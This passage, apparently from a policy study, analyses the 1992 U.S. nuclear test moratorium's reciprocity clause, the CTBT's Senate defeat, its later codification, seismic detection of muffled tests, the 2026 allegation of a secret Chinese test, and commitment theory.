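Most of the public argument was about the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which Clinton had sent to the Senate in September 1997. According to the Arms Control Association, Arlen Specter, a Pennsylvania Republican, said the Indian explosions made prompt ratification more important than ever. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on nuclear dangers made the same argument. Spring (1998) disagreed in *India's Nuclear Tests Show Folly of Rushing Test Ban Treaty*, written for the Heritage Foundation. He argued that the treaty could not take effect without India's ratification, so the Senate had no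 reason to hurry and should first see whether stockpile stewardship worked.

The sponsors of the 1992 law joined this argument on 27 May, the day before Pakistan's first tests. Exon, Hatfield and Mitchell, who had all left the Senate by then, wrote in the Washington Times that the Senate should approve the treaty that year. *Architects of U.S. test moratorium call for action on Test Ban Treaty*, a White House newsletter preserved by the Federation of American Scientists, credited them with a law that had "mandated an end to U.S. nuclear testing in 1992", although India's testing had ended that mandate 16 days earlier.

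Administration officials may have discussed the clause in private, but they had good reason not to raise it in public, since they wanted other governments to regard the American halt to testing as settled. The treaty's opponents could have cited the clause to demand a test, but stopping the treaty was more urgent to them.

### Why the United States did not use its freedom

The weapons laboratories had no pressing technical reason to test. Medalia records that in December 1998 the Secretaries of Energy and Defense certified that the stockpile had "no safety or reliability concerns that require underground testing at this time". As a senator in 1992, Defense Secretary William Cohen had wanted the ban to exempt safety tests.

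The Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998 did not create a military need for American testing either. Kyl had complained in 1996 that the United States learns nothing about its own warheads from another country's test, and the 1998 tests supported his point. The Congressional Research Service reported that India was worried about China and Pakistan, and that its new coalition government also hoped to rally support at home. Neither India nor Pakistan had any reason to doubt that American weapons worked, which is what an explosion in Nevada would have shown.

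An American test might have helped the country's rivals by giving them an excuse to test too. In 1999 Clinton said other countries would see the $4.5 billion a year the United States was spending on its stockpile as a big advantage under a test ban, and that he agreed, according to the Public Papers of the Presidents (1999). In November 2025 Siegfried Hecker, the former Los Alamos director whose views opponents of the moratorium had cited in 1992, similarly argued that a return to testing would let Russia and China catch up, because the United States has far more test data and better computers than either. The Congressional Research Service summarises his article and the opposing view of a former Trump official, who wanted tests of new weapons to keep the United States ahead of both countries combined.

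Clinton's signature on the treaty separately restrained the United States from testing, because signatories must not defeat a treaty's purpose, a rule Levin had cited in 1996. On 5 June 1998 the United States joined the four other established nuclear powers in calling on India and Pakistan to adhere to the treaty "immediately and unconditionally". An American test would have contradicted that demand and undercut the sanctions, which other governments, including Japan and Germany, had reinforced with penalties of their own.

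The condition of the Nevada site would have delayed a test but not prevented one. Since 1993 the government had aimed to be able to test within 24 to 36 months of a presidential decision. If Clinton had ordered a test on 11 May 1998, it would have taken place between May 2000 and May 2001 on that schedule, possibly after he left office. The delay made a quick reply to India impractical, but it does not explain why later presidents did not test either.

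Cost is an even weaker explanation. The entire testing budget for fiscal year 1993 was less than a tenth of the later annual cost of stewardship, so the government could have afforded a test.

Domestic politics also favoured restraint. A survey published in July 1999 found that 82 percent of Americans wanted the Senate to approve the treaty. When the Senate rejected it, several senators who voted against it made clear that they still wanted to keep the moratorium.

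### The Senate rejects the treaty

Helms refused to hold hearings on the treaty for two years. He wanted the Senate to deal first with changes to the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences and with the Kyoto Protocol, neither of which Clinton had yet submitted. In July 1999 all 45 Democratic senators wrote to demand hearings, and in September Byron Dorgan of North Dakota threatened to hold up other Senate business. Trent Lott, the Republican leader, knew he had enough votes to defeat the treaty. He surprised the Democrats by offering 18 hours of debate followed by an early vote, and they reluctantly accepted, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium*.

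The hearings lasted three days. James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, testified that confidence in the warheads would inevitably decline without tests. The three laboratory directors said the country was entering "uncharted waters" and that nobody could guarantee stewardship would succeed. When Levin pressed them, they said they supported the treaty, provided Congress fully funded stewardship and adopted Clinton's safeguards, including his promise to withdraw if a critical weapon failed. Cohen testified in favour of ratification.

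By then the treaty's supporters were trying to postpone the vote. Sixty-two senators signed a letter asking for a delay, and Clinton asked for one in writing, though he would not promise to leave the treaty alone for the rest of his term. Under Senate rules any one senator could block the postponement, and a small group including Helms and Kyl did so. They may have been motivated by a concern raised in an article in the Congressional Record (1999), that the treaty would continue to bind the United States for the foreseeable future if senators merely shelved it.

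On 13 October the treaty received 48 votes, 19 short of the two-thirds it needed, with 51 against and one senator voting "present". Only four Republicans supported it. Harry Reid and Richard Bryan of Nevada, who had fought the moratorium in 1992, voted for the treaty. Pete Domenici of New Mexico, who had voted in 1996 to leave section 507 as it was, voted against it.

Clinton announced within hours that the moratorium would continue, and Republicans who had just defeated the treaty agreed. "We should continue our moratorium on testing," said Thad Cochran of Mississippi. John Warner of Virginia, the chairman of the Armed Services Committee, saw "no technical urgency" to resume testing, according to the State Department's *Congressional Report* (International Information Programs, 1999). George W. Bush, then running for president, also opposed the treaty and supported the moratorium.

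Some supporters of the treaty expected its defeat to lead to new tests abroad. Spurgeon Keeny of the Arms Control Association predicted in the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Rebuffs Clinton, Rejects Treaty to Ban Nuclear Testing* that India and Pakistan would soon resume testing. They did not, and in 2004 they jointly reaffirmed their moratoria.

The United States kept its moratorium after the Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 and George W. Bush, who opposed ratification, became president. Bush's spokesman said in January 2002 that the country would keep to its no-testing policy but reserved the right to test if the safety or reliability of the stockpile required it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Comprehensive Test Ban News*. The first Trump administration and the Biden administration restated the moratorium in their 2018 and 2022 nuclear policy reviews. The lack of a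 technical need to test and the fear of setting off foreign tests outlasted the treaty's prospects in the Senate, so they probably restrained the United States more than Clinton's signature on the treaty did.

### How the text moved through the U.S. Code

The U.S. Code arranges permanent federal law by subject in numbered titles. Section 507 was part of a spending act and didn't clearly belong under any of these subjects, so the editors first printed it in a note in title 42, which covers public health and welfare. Congress has since put subsection (f) in two more places, as the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* and the current text of title 10 show.

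| Date | Act | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 October 1992 | Public Law 102-377 | The original text, later printed in a note under 42 U.S.C. 2121 |
| 24 November 2003 | Public Law 108-136 | Subsection (f) alone moves to 50 U.S.C. 2530 |
| 2 January 2013 | Public Law 112-239 | The ban becomes paragraph (a); a new paragraph (b) concerns atmospheric tests |
| 18 December 2025 | Public Law 119-60 | Congress repeals 50 U.S.C. 2530 and enacts the same text as 10 U.S.C. 6121 |

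In the 2003 transfer, Congress mistakenly cited Public Law 102-337 instead of 102-377, but the Code's editors moved the right provision "to reflect the probable intent of Congress". Nobody seems to have read the clause closely enough to ask whether it still had any effect.

The 2013 amendment did not change the wording of the underground ban. It added a paragraph that bars funding for maintaining the ability to test in the atmosphere and, unlike the underground ban, has no exception for foreign tests. The same act repealed a neighbouring section from 1993 on funding to maintain the technical ability to resume underground tests in Nevada.

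Congress probably kept reprinting the ban as part of reorganising nuclear weapons law, without making a new decision about tests. The 2003 act transferred the clause as one item in a long list, and the 2025 act placed it in a new chapter on the nuclear stockpile. Drafters of such reorganisations usually carry the old text over unchanged so that members do not have to reopen old disputes. Keeping the ban had no drawback, because it no longer prevented anything. Deleting it would have invited a fight over nuclear testing, and some governments might have taken the deletion as a sign that the United States meant to resume.

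The 2025 act probably did not revive the ban. The exception still depends on a foreign test after 30 September 1996, and India, Pakistan and North Korea had all conducted one before the new section took effect. Courts also generally presume that Congress does not change the substance of a law when it merely rearranges it. A lawyer who opposed testing might argue that the act revived the ban, on the principle that Congress does not enact provisions without effect. But to restore it, Congress would have had to choose a later date or remove the exception.

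### What became of subsections (a) to (e)

Subsections (b) to (e), which set the halt, the reporting rules and the quota, had run their course by the end of 1996.

Subsection (a), the permanent condition on funding, may still apply if Congress has never repealed it. It allowed spending on a test only if "this section" permitted the test. The Code's account of the 2003 transfer mentions only subsection (f).

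Its effect would then depend on an accident of drafting. Before 2003, subsection (a) referred to a section that included the reciprocity clause, so the Indian test plausibly lifted the restriction on funding as well as the one on testing. Since Congress moved the clause, section 507 has contained only the expired rules for the 1990s, none of which permits a test today. Read literally, subsection (a) would now deny funding for every American nuclear explosion. The better reading is that Congress did not mean to impose a new spending ban by moving the clause, but an opponent of testing could argue for the literal reading in court or in a budget dispute.

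The literal reading has not visibly influenced policy. The Congressional Research Service describes American restraint as a "voluntary moratorium" and notes that several foreign states have tested since 1996. Subsection (f) does not prevent a President from ordering an underground test without congressional permission. The treaties of 1963 and 1974 still restrict the place and size of any test. The test-ban treaty has not entered into force, though the United States remains a signatory.

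A President would still need money and time. In a 2012 study cited in the same Congressional Research Service report, the National Academies of Sciences found that environmental, health and safety rules would delay a test more than equipment repairs would. The government asserts in its stockpile plan that a President could waive such legal restrictions by declaring a national emergency.

### Attempts to prepare for tests or forbid them

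After 1998 Congress mainly disputed how quickly the United States should be able to test. In June 2001 the House Appropriations Committee refused to add money to shorten the preparation time, because neither the President nor the committees responsible for defence had asked for it. In May 2002 the House passed a defence bill that called for the ability to test within a year. Medalia reports that in May 2003 the Senate voted 98 to 1 for a bill that set a target of 18 months by October 2006 but let the Secretary of Energy choose a different period. Support for a shorter period later faded, and by 2025 the goal was still the 24 to 36 months that Clinton had set. The government had provided no separate budget for test readiness since fiscal year 2010, and instead paid for the necessary skills and equipment through other weapons programmes, including subcritical experiments.

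In May 2020, newspapers reported that Trump administration officials had discussed an explosive nuclear test. Some advocates thought a test would help bring Russia and China into arms talks. The Senate's defence bill that summer included $10 million to shorten preparations for a test, while the House voted to deny money for any explosive test. The final act included neither provision.

On 30 October 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries. Dina Titus, a Democrat who represents Las Vegas, responded with a bill to prohibit explosive tests and deny funding for them. In mid-December the Congressional Research Service reported that it was still unclear what policy change, if any, would follow the announcement. The annual defence act, which became law two days later, moved the 1992 ban into title 10 but kept the words "after September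 30, 1996", so the President remained as free to order an underground test as before.

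## Who decides whether a rival has tested?

India announced its tests in 1998, so no American official had to determine whether the trigger in subsection (f) had been met. A secret test is much harder to confirm. In February 2026 the State Department accused China of conducting one on 22 June 2020. China denied it, and neither the treaty organisation nor independent seismologists could tell who was right. If the 1992 ban had still been in force in June 2020, nobody outside the two governments could have said with confidence whether it had ended.

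### What the sensors can pick up

The CTBTO collects data from the International Monitoring System, which had 307 certified stations out of a planned 337 in February 2026. Seismic stations record waves in rock, hydroacoustic stations record sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations record sound in the air too low for people to hear. Radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive material, which can prove that an explosion was nuclear. For underground tests, the seismic stations usually matter most, because a well-sealed explosion may release little or no radioactive gas.

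The CTBTO (2026) stated on 17 February that its monitoring network can identify nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 percent of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation, had been less careful the previous October, saying in a CTBTO (2025) statement that the system "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion".

The detection limit varies from place to place. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, estimated that the organisation's reviewed catalogue for the region around Lop Nur, the Chinese test site, is complete only down to about magnitude 4. Analysts can detect smaller events by comparing new recordings with the stored recording of an earlier event from nearly the same spot. Kitov writes that this method, waveform cross-correlation, lowers the detection threshold by an order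 of magnitude. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, cites a 2020 report in which two experts at the Livermore laboratory wrote that stored recordings of past explosions at known test sites might reveal new ones of a few tons or less.

Detecting an event is easier than identifying it. An explosion pushes outward in every direction and produces strong compressional waves, while an earthquake, in which two blocks of rock slip past each other, usually produces stronger shear waves. Comparing the two kinds of wave works well when many stations have a clear recording. In February 2022 an event of magnitude 4.8 occurred close to Lop Nur. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) compared its waves with older recordings and found that they looked more like those of the region's earthquakes than those of China's past tests. For a much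 smaller event there may be only one good recording, which makes the comparison far less reliable.

### How a cavity muffles an explosion

In an ordinary underground test, the device is in close contact with the surrounding rock, and much of the shock wave passes straight into the rock. A tester can weaken the seismic signal by decoupling, which means setting off the device inside a large chamber. The hot gas then spreads its pressure over a much bigger surface and pushes the walls less violently. The United States tried this in the Sterling test, inside a Mississippi salt dome. Kitov writes that the Soviet Union hid an explosion at Azgir from seismic stations abroad by setting it off in a cavity left by an earlier one.

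Liang summarises figures from a 2012 report by the National Academies of Sciences. The largest recorded reduction in apparent yield was by a factor of 70, in salt. The report's estimate for harder rock was a factor of 20 to 40. Dividing the actual yield by these factors gives the following apparent yields.

| Actual yield | Apparent yield in hard rock | Apparent yield in salt, at best |
|---|---|---|
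| 100 tons | 2.5 to 5 tons | 1.4 tons |
| 300 tons | 7.5 to 15 tons | 4 tons |
| 1 kiloton | 25 to 50 tons | 14 tons |
| 10 kilotons | 250 to 500 tons | 143 tons |

A tester could in theory keep even a 10-kiloton explosion below the network's 500-tonne limit, but doing so would be very difficult. Kitov estimates that a one-kiloton explosion needs a cavity about 20 metres in radius, which means digging out more than 33,000 cubic metres of rock. A larger explosion would need a larger cavity. Workers would have to dispose of the rubble without anyone noticing it in satellite images. The tester also cannot be sure how well the cavity will muffle the explosion. If the designers expect it to reduce the signal by a factor of 40 and it achieves only a factor of 10, the signal will be four times as large as they planned.

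Kitov warns that vaporised material may also seep to the surface through cracks in hard rock and expose a test that no seismometer could identify. Thick layers of salt would seal it in. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, consider the site well suited to muffled tests because it lies in a salt lake. But Liang notes that China's earlier tests there were in granite and other rock, so the hard-rock column of the table is probably the better guide.

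### What counts as a test

Better sensors would not settle every dispute, because governments also disagree about what they are looking for. Section 507 leaves "nuclear test" undefined, while Clinton's zero-yield standard rules out any self-sustaining chain reaction. Applied to the main kinds of experiment, these rules give different answers:

| Event | Under the zero-yield standard | Would it lift a ban worded like subsection (f)? | Could outsiders establish it? |
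|---|---|---|---|
| Subcritical experiment | Allowed | Probably not | Not without access to the site |
| Hydronuclear experiment with a yield of a few pounds | Prohibited | Unclear | Almost certainly not |
| Muffled explosion of a few hundred tons | Prohibited | Yes | They might detect it without being able to identify it |
| Ordinary explosion of one kiloton | Prohibited | Yes | Yes |

By May 2024 the United States had conducted 34 subcritical experiments since its moratorium began, according to the Congressional Research Service, and officials planned to reach three a year by the end of the decade. These experiments take place underground at the old Nevada test site. A 2009 post on the blog Arms Control Wonk argued that China probably does similar work at Lop Nur. New tunnels and drilling there are therefore weak evidence of a banned explosion, since a country would need much the same facilities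 for permitted experiments.

Liang writes that all the negotiating parties understood the treaty to prohibit any self-sustaining chain reaction, while Rodgers and Bermudez write that it has no agreed definition of what it prohibits. Both can be right, because the negotiators reached an understanding but did not write it into the text. The Congressional Research Service cites a National Academies report that found Russia and China may regard hydronuclear experiments as permitted. If they do, an American official could truthfully accuse Russia of an explosion with a nuclear yield while a Russian official sincerely denied having tested.

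Subsection (f) refers only to whether a foreign state "conducts a nuclear test", so a lawyer could argue either way about an experiment that was never supposed to have a yield. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that China might have conducted a safety experiment that released more energy than its designers intended. The United States had such an accident in December 1957, when a safety test called Coulomb-C produced 500 tons and forced an evacuation of part of the Nevada site.

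The smallest tests also matter least militarily. According to Liang's summary of the 2012 National Academies report, an experiment barely above the threshold for a chain reaction helps mainly with safety, some problems in computer codes, and certain simple fission designs. Tests between 100 tons and one kiloton are more useful because designers can use them to improve implosion weapons and check some new ones. A law that treats every yield alike would lift the ban even for a test that gives the rival almost no military benefit.

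### The accusations since 2019

In 2019 the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was "probably" conducting low-yield tests. Since then, the State Department's annual compliance reports have stated that Russia conducted weapons experiments with a nuclear yield. The department was more cautious about China. Its August 2019 report said that China had "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018", but did not conclude that China had violated the test-ban treaty. The phrase "tests or experiments" could cover subcritical work, which the United States also does.

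On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the undersecretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted a "yield-producing nuclear test on June 22 of 2020" (Michigan Public, 2026). He also said that China had used decoupling to hide its tests and was preparing for others with yields in the hundreds of tons. Liang calls this the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations under the treaty. According to the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, the Washington Post reported in March that American intelligence agencies believed China had conducted a series of very small tests.

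China's foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" and said that Washington was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that "Neither Russia nor China has conducted any nuclear tests", as translated in torre.news' *US ramps up nuclear claims against China*. In July 2026, *Holding the line*, an opinion article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, presented thirty years without a test as proof of Chinese restraint.

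### The evidence for 22 June 2020

On 17 February 2026, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that a station in Kazakhstan, 720 kilometres from Lop Nur, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event in 2020, according to a Reuters report carried in ThePrint's *‘Not consistent with earthquake’* (2026). Yeaw said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion, and that the data did not fit an earthquake or mining blasts. Ten documented tests at Lop Nur between 1990 and 1996 had magnitudes between 4.9 and 6.5, the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026) notes. Ground motion increases tenfold with each whole step in magnitude, so even the weakest of those tests shook the ground about 140 times as hard as the 2020 event.

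On the day of DiNanno's speech, the CTBTO (2026) said that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at the time in question, and that more detailed analyses had not altered this. Eleven days later, on 17 February, it reported two very small events, 12 seconds apart, at 9:18 a.m. GMT. It said they were far below its 500-tonne limit and that the data alone could not establish their cause. The two statements are compatible, but the first could easily have suggested that the instruments had recorded nothing. The second also fits poorly with Yeaw's account of a single explosion, because it places the two events about 60 kilometres apart, although locations for such weak signals are very uncertain.

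NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological foundation, found the signal independently. It reported strong compressional waves, which can point to an explosion, but warned that earthquakes can look the same when only one station has a good recording. It said it could neither confirm nor refute the American claim. NORSAR seismologist Dando said in NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) that there was no "really strong conclusive evidence" and that a natural event was still possible.

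Kitov reprocessed three days of the network's data with cross-correlation and found 30 possible events in the wider region, 12 of them on 22 June, but did not identify any as a nuclear test. Twenty of the 30 occurred between 6:00 and 15:00 Greenwich time, which led Kitov to suspect open-pit mining and other industrial activity. The alleged test also falls within those hours. The timing doesn't establish the cause of any particular event, but the results show how much ordinary activity an analyst has to rule out for events of this size.

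Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images of Lop Nur's northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They pointed out that the site is large, and that a test might have left no visible trace or taken place elsewhere on the site.

The American government may know more than it has published. *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing*, a news article in *Science*, lists other possible evidence: images of a containment vessel before its installation, intercepted conversations among weapons scientists, or radioactive traces collected by American aircraft. Officials have not said whether they have any of this. Paul Richards, a geophysicist at Columbia University, told *Science* that data from more seismic stations could settle the question. China's earthquake agency runs a large network, but foreigners have little access to it.

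The public evidence therefore justifies suspicion but not a finding. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests*, from the German foreign-policy institute SWP, came to much the same view. It called the seismic data inconclusive but noted that Beijing had offered no convincing explanation, and it advised the German government to take the possibility of a violation seriously. The case against Russia is harder for outsiders to assess because it concerns experiments that may be too small for any distant seismometer to detect. In the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30*, Kimball said in October 2026 that nobody had independently confirmed the accusations against either country.

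### "On an equal basis"

In October 2025, more than three months before DiNanno's speech, President Trump wrote on social media that "because of other countries testing programs" he had told the Department of War, his administration's name for the Defense Department, to start testing nuclear weapons on an equal basis. He did not say which country had tested or what it had tested.

Russia had just announced successful trials of the Burevestnik missile and the Poseidon underwater drone. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that these were tests of delivery systems, without nuclear explosions. They at first thought Trump might want similar tests, since the Pentagon is responsible for missiles and the Department of Energy for warheads. But the United States already tests its missiles regularly.

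Officials gave different explanations. Vice President J. D. Vance said that "sometimes you've got to test" an arsenal to make sure it works, and added that the American one does. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said on 31 October that "resuming testing" was responsible and would make nuclear conflict less likely. Two days later Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the plans were to test a weapon's other parts and that these tests were "not nuclear explosions" (Losey, 2025, *Experts*).

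Wright's version has been right so far. By December 2026 the United States had not carried out a nuclear explosion in response to the instruction. But if the government needs 24 to 36 months to prepare one, an order given in October 2025 could not have produced a test before October 2027.

Vladimir Putin stated his own reciprocal condition in October 2025: "If tests are conducted by others, we will respond in kind." The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reported that by September 2026 Moscow was blaming the United States for the treaty's failure to enter into force. China urged the United States to join the other four established nuclear powers in renewing their commitment to a moratorium. All three governments say they would prefer restraint or would only match others, but testing on an equal basis means little if they disagree about what the others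 have done. If Russia conducts hydronuclear experiments, the equal response would be an experiment with a yield of a few pounds, which would be useless as a show of strength because nobody could see it.

Washington also began to look for better evidence. In September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that American officials had been holding quiet talks with China about its growing arsenal and its compliance with the test ban (cited in Political Wire, *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests*, 2026). By October the administration was pressing for each country to let the other visit its nuclear sites (Atwood and Winkie, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, 2026). Arms control groups had proposed confidence-building measures at test sites as early as 2005. The test ban treaty allows short-notice inspections only once it enters into force.

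On 30 September 2026, thirty years after the cutoff in section 507, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons agency, set off chemical explosives in a tunnel at the Nevada site to learn how to detect muffled nuclear tests. The NNSA (2026) said that the team added tracer materials to the explosion and took measurements with seismometers, accelerometers, infrasound and electromagnetic sensors, and gas samplers. Scientists will use the data to check their models and improve detection software. Combining seismic and gas measurements is sensible because testing in a cavity weakens the seismic signal but does not necessarily stop gas from escaping.

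The NNSA's announcement treats the Chinese test as an established fact. A better American detector will improve what the President knows, but other governments will still have to trust the President's account. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that similar Nevada experiments between 2021 and 2023 may explain why DiNanno was much more definite than earlier officials. China says Washington wanted an excuse to test, and nobody can choose between these explanations without seeing the evidence.

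### Three ways to establish the trigger

Congress could have handled disputes like this in at least three ways. It chose an automatic trigger, under which a foreign test lifts the ban whether or not anyone announces the test. A presidential certification, which the House and Cohen both proposed in 1992, would have kept the ban in force until the President formally stated that a foreign state had tested. Congress could also have required the President to submit such a finding for review. The finding might then take effect unless Congress voted to stop it, as with the reports under section 507, or the ban might continue until Congress voted to approve the finding.

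| Design | False alarm | Hidden test | Leader who wants to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic trigger | Does not lift the ban, but nobody has the job of saying so | Lifts the ban without public notice | Can assert that a test took place |
| Presidential certification | Can lift the ban if the President signs | President can act on secret intelligence or ignore it | Has to sign a formal finding |
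| Finding that Congress can block | Leaves time to correct the error | Committees can examine secret evidence | Can veto a vote against the finding |
| Finding that Congress must approve | Ban stays unless Congress makes the same mistake | Ban may stay after a real test if Congress is not convinced | Needs a majority in both chambers |

After two earthquakes in northern Iran in late 2024, social media users claimed that Iran had secretly tested a bomb, a claim that Floyd rejected, according to the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw. Under an automatic trigger, such a claim has no legal effect, because the ban ends only if a foreign state has actually tested. But a President who believed the claim could order a test and say that the ban had ended. Opponents might sue, but judges would probably be reluctant to decide whether a foreign state had tested. Certification makes one person responsible for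 the decision, but a mistaken certification would lift the ban even though no foreign state had tested, unless the law provided a way to correct it.

Allowing time for review helps guard against false alarms. The treaty organisation's fuller statement came eleven days after DiNanno's speech, and NORSAR's assessment came two days after that. Under the first two designs, a President could have decided before either appeared, while Congress would have had both during a review of 60 or 90 days.

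The main weakness of the automatic trigger is that a test can be hidden. Suppose that India, Pakistan and North Korea had never tested, that the American ban was still in force in 2020, and that DiNanno is right that China tested on 22 June of that year. The ban would have ended that day, but the public would not have learned of it for more than five and a half years. Meanwhile, the printed law would have appeared to forbid testing that was in fact legal. If DiNanno is wrong, the ban would still be in force even though the government insisted it had ended.

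A President who has to certify that a rival has tested can use intelligence that is not in a seismic catalogue. The law could also specify how certain the agencies must be. In 2019 officials used the word "probably" about both Russia and China, and Congress might reasonably want more certainty than that before it gave up a ban. The law could require the President to attach the intelligence agencies' assessments, including any disagreement among them. Congressional committees could read the secret parts, but members would have difficulty explaining their votes to a public that could not read them.

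A leader who already wants to test would prefer an automatic trigger. Trump did not need one in 2025, because the ban had lapsed in 1998, but his post shows how little proof such a leader might offer. Under an automatic trigger, the Russian experiments in the compliance reports would have been enough to claim that the ban had ended. To certify a test, the President would have to name a country and a date in a document that later evidence could contradict. This requirement would not stop a determined President, which was Mitchell's objection to certification in 1992. A certification that a rival has tested is harder to sign in bad faith than one about the national interest, because it concerns an event, but if the explosion was small, few outsiders could prove the President wrong.

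A congressional right to block the finding adds less protection than it seems to, because the President could veto the resolution. Only a requirement that Congress approve the finding would reliably stop a President who had support from fewer than half the members. But Congress might then refuse to approve the finding after a real violation, perhaps because members distrusted the President or did not want to offend the other country.

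A law could use different rules for large and small explosions. The ban could end automatically, as it did in 1998, if the international network identified an explosion above about 500 tonnes or a government announced its own test. For anything smaller, the President would have to certify the test and Congress would have to approve the finding. A rival could still gain something from tests below that threshold, especially muffled ones that were larger than they appeared, and Congress might be slow to respond. But a review of two or three months would matter little to a country that needs at least two years to prepare a test of its own, particularly if the law let preparations begin during the review.

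## Did the clause work as a commitment?

In the reciprocity clause, the United States promised not to test as long as no foreign state did, and threatened that it might test if one did. Another government had a reason to hold back only if it believed both the promise and the threat. Section 507 made the promise fairly believable, because a President who wanted to break it needed a new law. It did much less to make the threat believable, because a President could choose not to resume testing after a foreign test, as Clinton did in 1998.

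### Tying one's own hands

After 1945 the United States promised to defend countries around the world, but its enemies had reason to doubt that it would go to war to keep those promises. As Reiter (2025) recounts in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, the economist Thomas Schelling proposed a solution from game theory in the 1950s. A state can make a commitment more credible by making it impossible or very damaging to back out. The standard example is an army that burns the bridge behind it, so that it can't retreat and the enemy has to believe it will fight.

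Schelling also pointed out, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), that a threat burdens the side that made it when it fails, because it then has to be carried out, while a promise does so when it succeeds, because it then has to be kept. Had the reciprocity clause worked perfectly, the United States would have given up underground tests for good. When India tested anyway, the United States had to either conduct a test it did not need or leave its threat unfulfilled, and it did not test.

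The political scientist James Fearon applied this idea to international crises in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994). In his model, two leaders in a public dispute keep deciding whether to fight, give way or raise the stakes. A leader who gives way suffers audience costs, the political damage from retreating from a public commitment, and these costs grow the longer the dispute lasts. A leader who is bluffing does not want them to build up, so each side can learn how much the other cares from its persistence.

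Three years later, in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways for leaders to show resolve. Tying hands means creating a penalty that the leader will suffer only if they fail to follow through. Sinking costs means spending money immediately that can't be recovered, for example by mobilising troops. Slantchev, another political scientist, applies the distinction to promises as well as threats, and argues that military actions often do both at once.

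Section 507 mostly tied the government's hands. The closest thing to a sunk cost was the money spent keeping the Nevada site ready, including pay for staff who could not test during the nine-month halt. But this spending supports the threat to test, and may make the promise not to test look less sincere. The same problem arises today. The Congressional Research Service reports that, under a 2022 policy, the government is expected to be able to test a weapon from the existing stockpile, with limited instruments, within 36 months. It also cites a former Trump administration official who wants "immediate test readiness" so that a President can respond more freely to adversaries' actions. Such readiness might make the threat to test more convincing to a rival, but the rival might also conclude that the United States was about to test first.

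Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, notes that scholars often confused commitment with signalling before Fearon distinguished them. A signal shows other governments what a leader already intends, while a commitment changes the consequences of what the leader does later. Section 507 was useless as a signal of President Bush's intentions, since he signed it under protest and promised to seek a different law. It could still matter as a commitment, because commitments matter most when the person they bind would rather do something else.

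### What a law adds to a President's word

A President can abandon a personal pledge by making a new statement, but changing section 507 required a new law. A President who wanted to test before any foreign state did would have needed majorities in both the House and the Senate. If Congress wanted tests and the President did not, it would have needed two-thirds of each chamber to override his veto, and even then could not easily have made him order a test.

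These hurdles had practical effects. Bush never got the new legislation he promised. In June 1996 the Senate set aside the Kyl–Reid amendment, which would have loosened the law, by only 53 votes to 45. If five of the 53 had changed sides, the amendment would have survived that vote, but it would still have needed the House's agreement and the signature of a President who opposed it.

Exon described the limit of this protection during the 1992 debate. According to the Congressional Record, he said that whatever the Senate did in an appropriations bill, an authorisation bill "or anything else cannot bind future Congresses". He hoped the amendment would serve as a model for later laws, which other members could then debate and amend.

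Exon was right, and his point applies to every American statute. A law increases the number of people who have to agree before the country breaks its promise, but they can still agree to break it. A foreign government deciding how far to trust the American ban in 1996 had to estimate whether they would. The close vote on Kyl–Reid was some reason for doubt, though Clinton's opposition offered some reassurance.

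The law gave no comparable support to the threat. Subsection (f) only permits an American test, so a President can decline to test without breaking the law. Congress could have bound the President by requiring a test in response, but this would have forced the United States to explode a weapon in 1998 because India had.

### Do voters punish leaders who go back on their word?

Most experiments on audience costs concern threats of war. In 2007 the political scientist Michael Tomz published one in which more than a thousand American adults read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. Some read that the President stayed out from the start, and others that the President threatened to push the invader back and then did not. Forty-nine percent disapproved of the President who made the empty threat, compared with 33 percent for the one who stayed out, so breaking the commitment raised disapproval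 by about 16 percentage points.

Tomz also tested what raises the political cost of backing down. According to Trager and Vavreck's *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (2011), he found that the cost was higher when the country backed down after fighting had begun, but found no evidence that displays of force before the fighting affected it. Trager and Vavreck take this as evidence against Fearon's 1994 model, in which leaders choose how much political cost to incur during a crisis.

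Later experiments complicated the 16-point figure. Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger showed in 2016 that some people who disapprove of an empty threat object to the threat itself and would have preferred the President to stay out. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found in 2012 that a President loses much less support for backing down if he explains that he has received new information.

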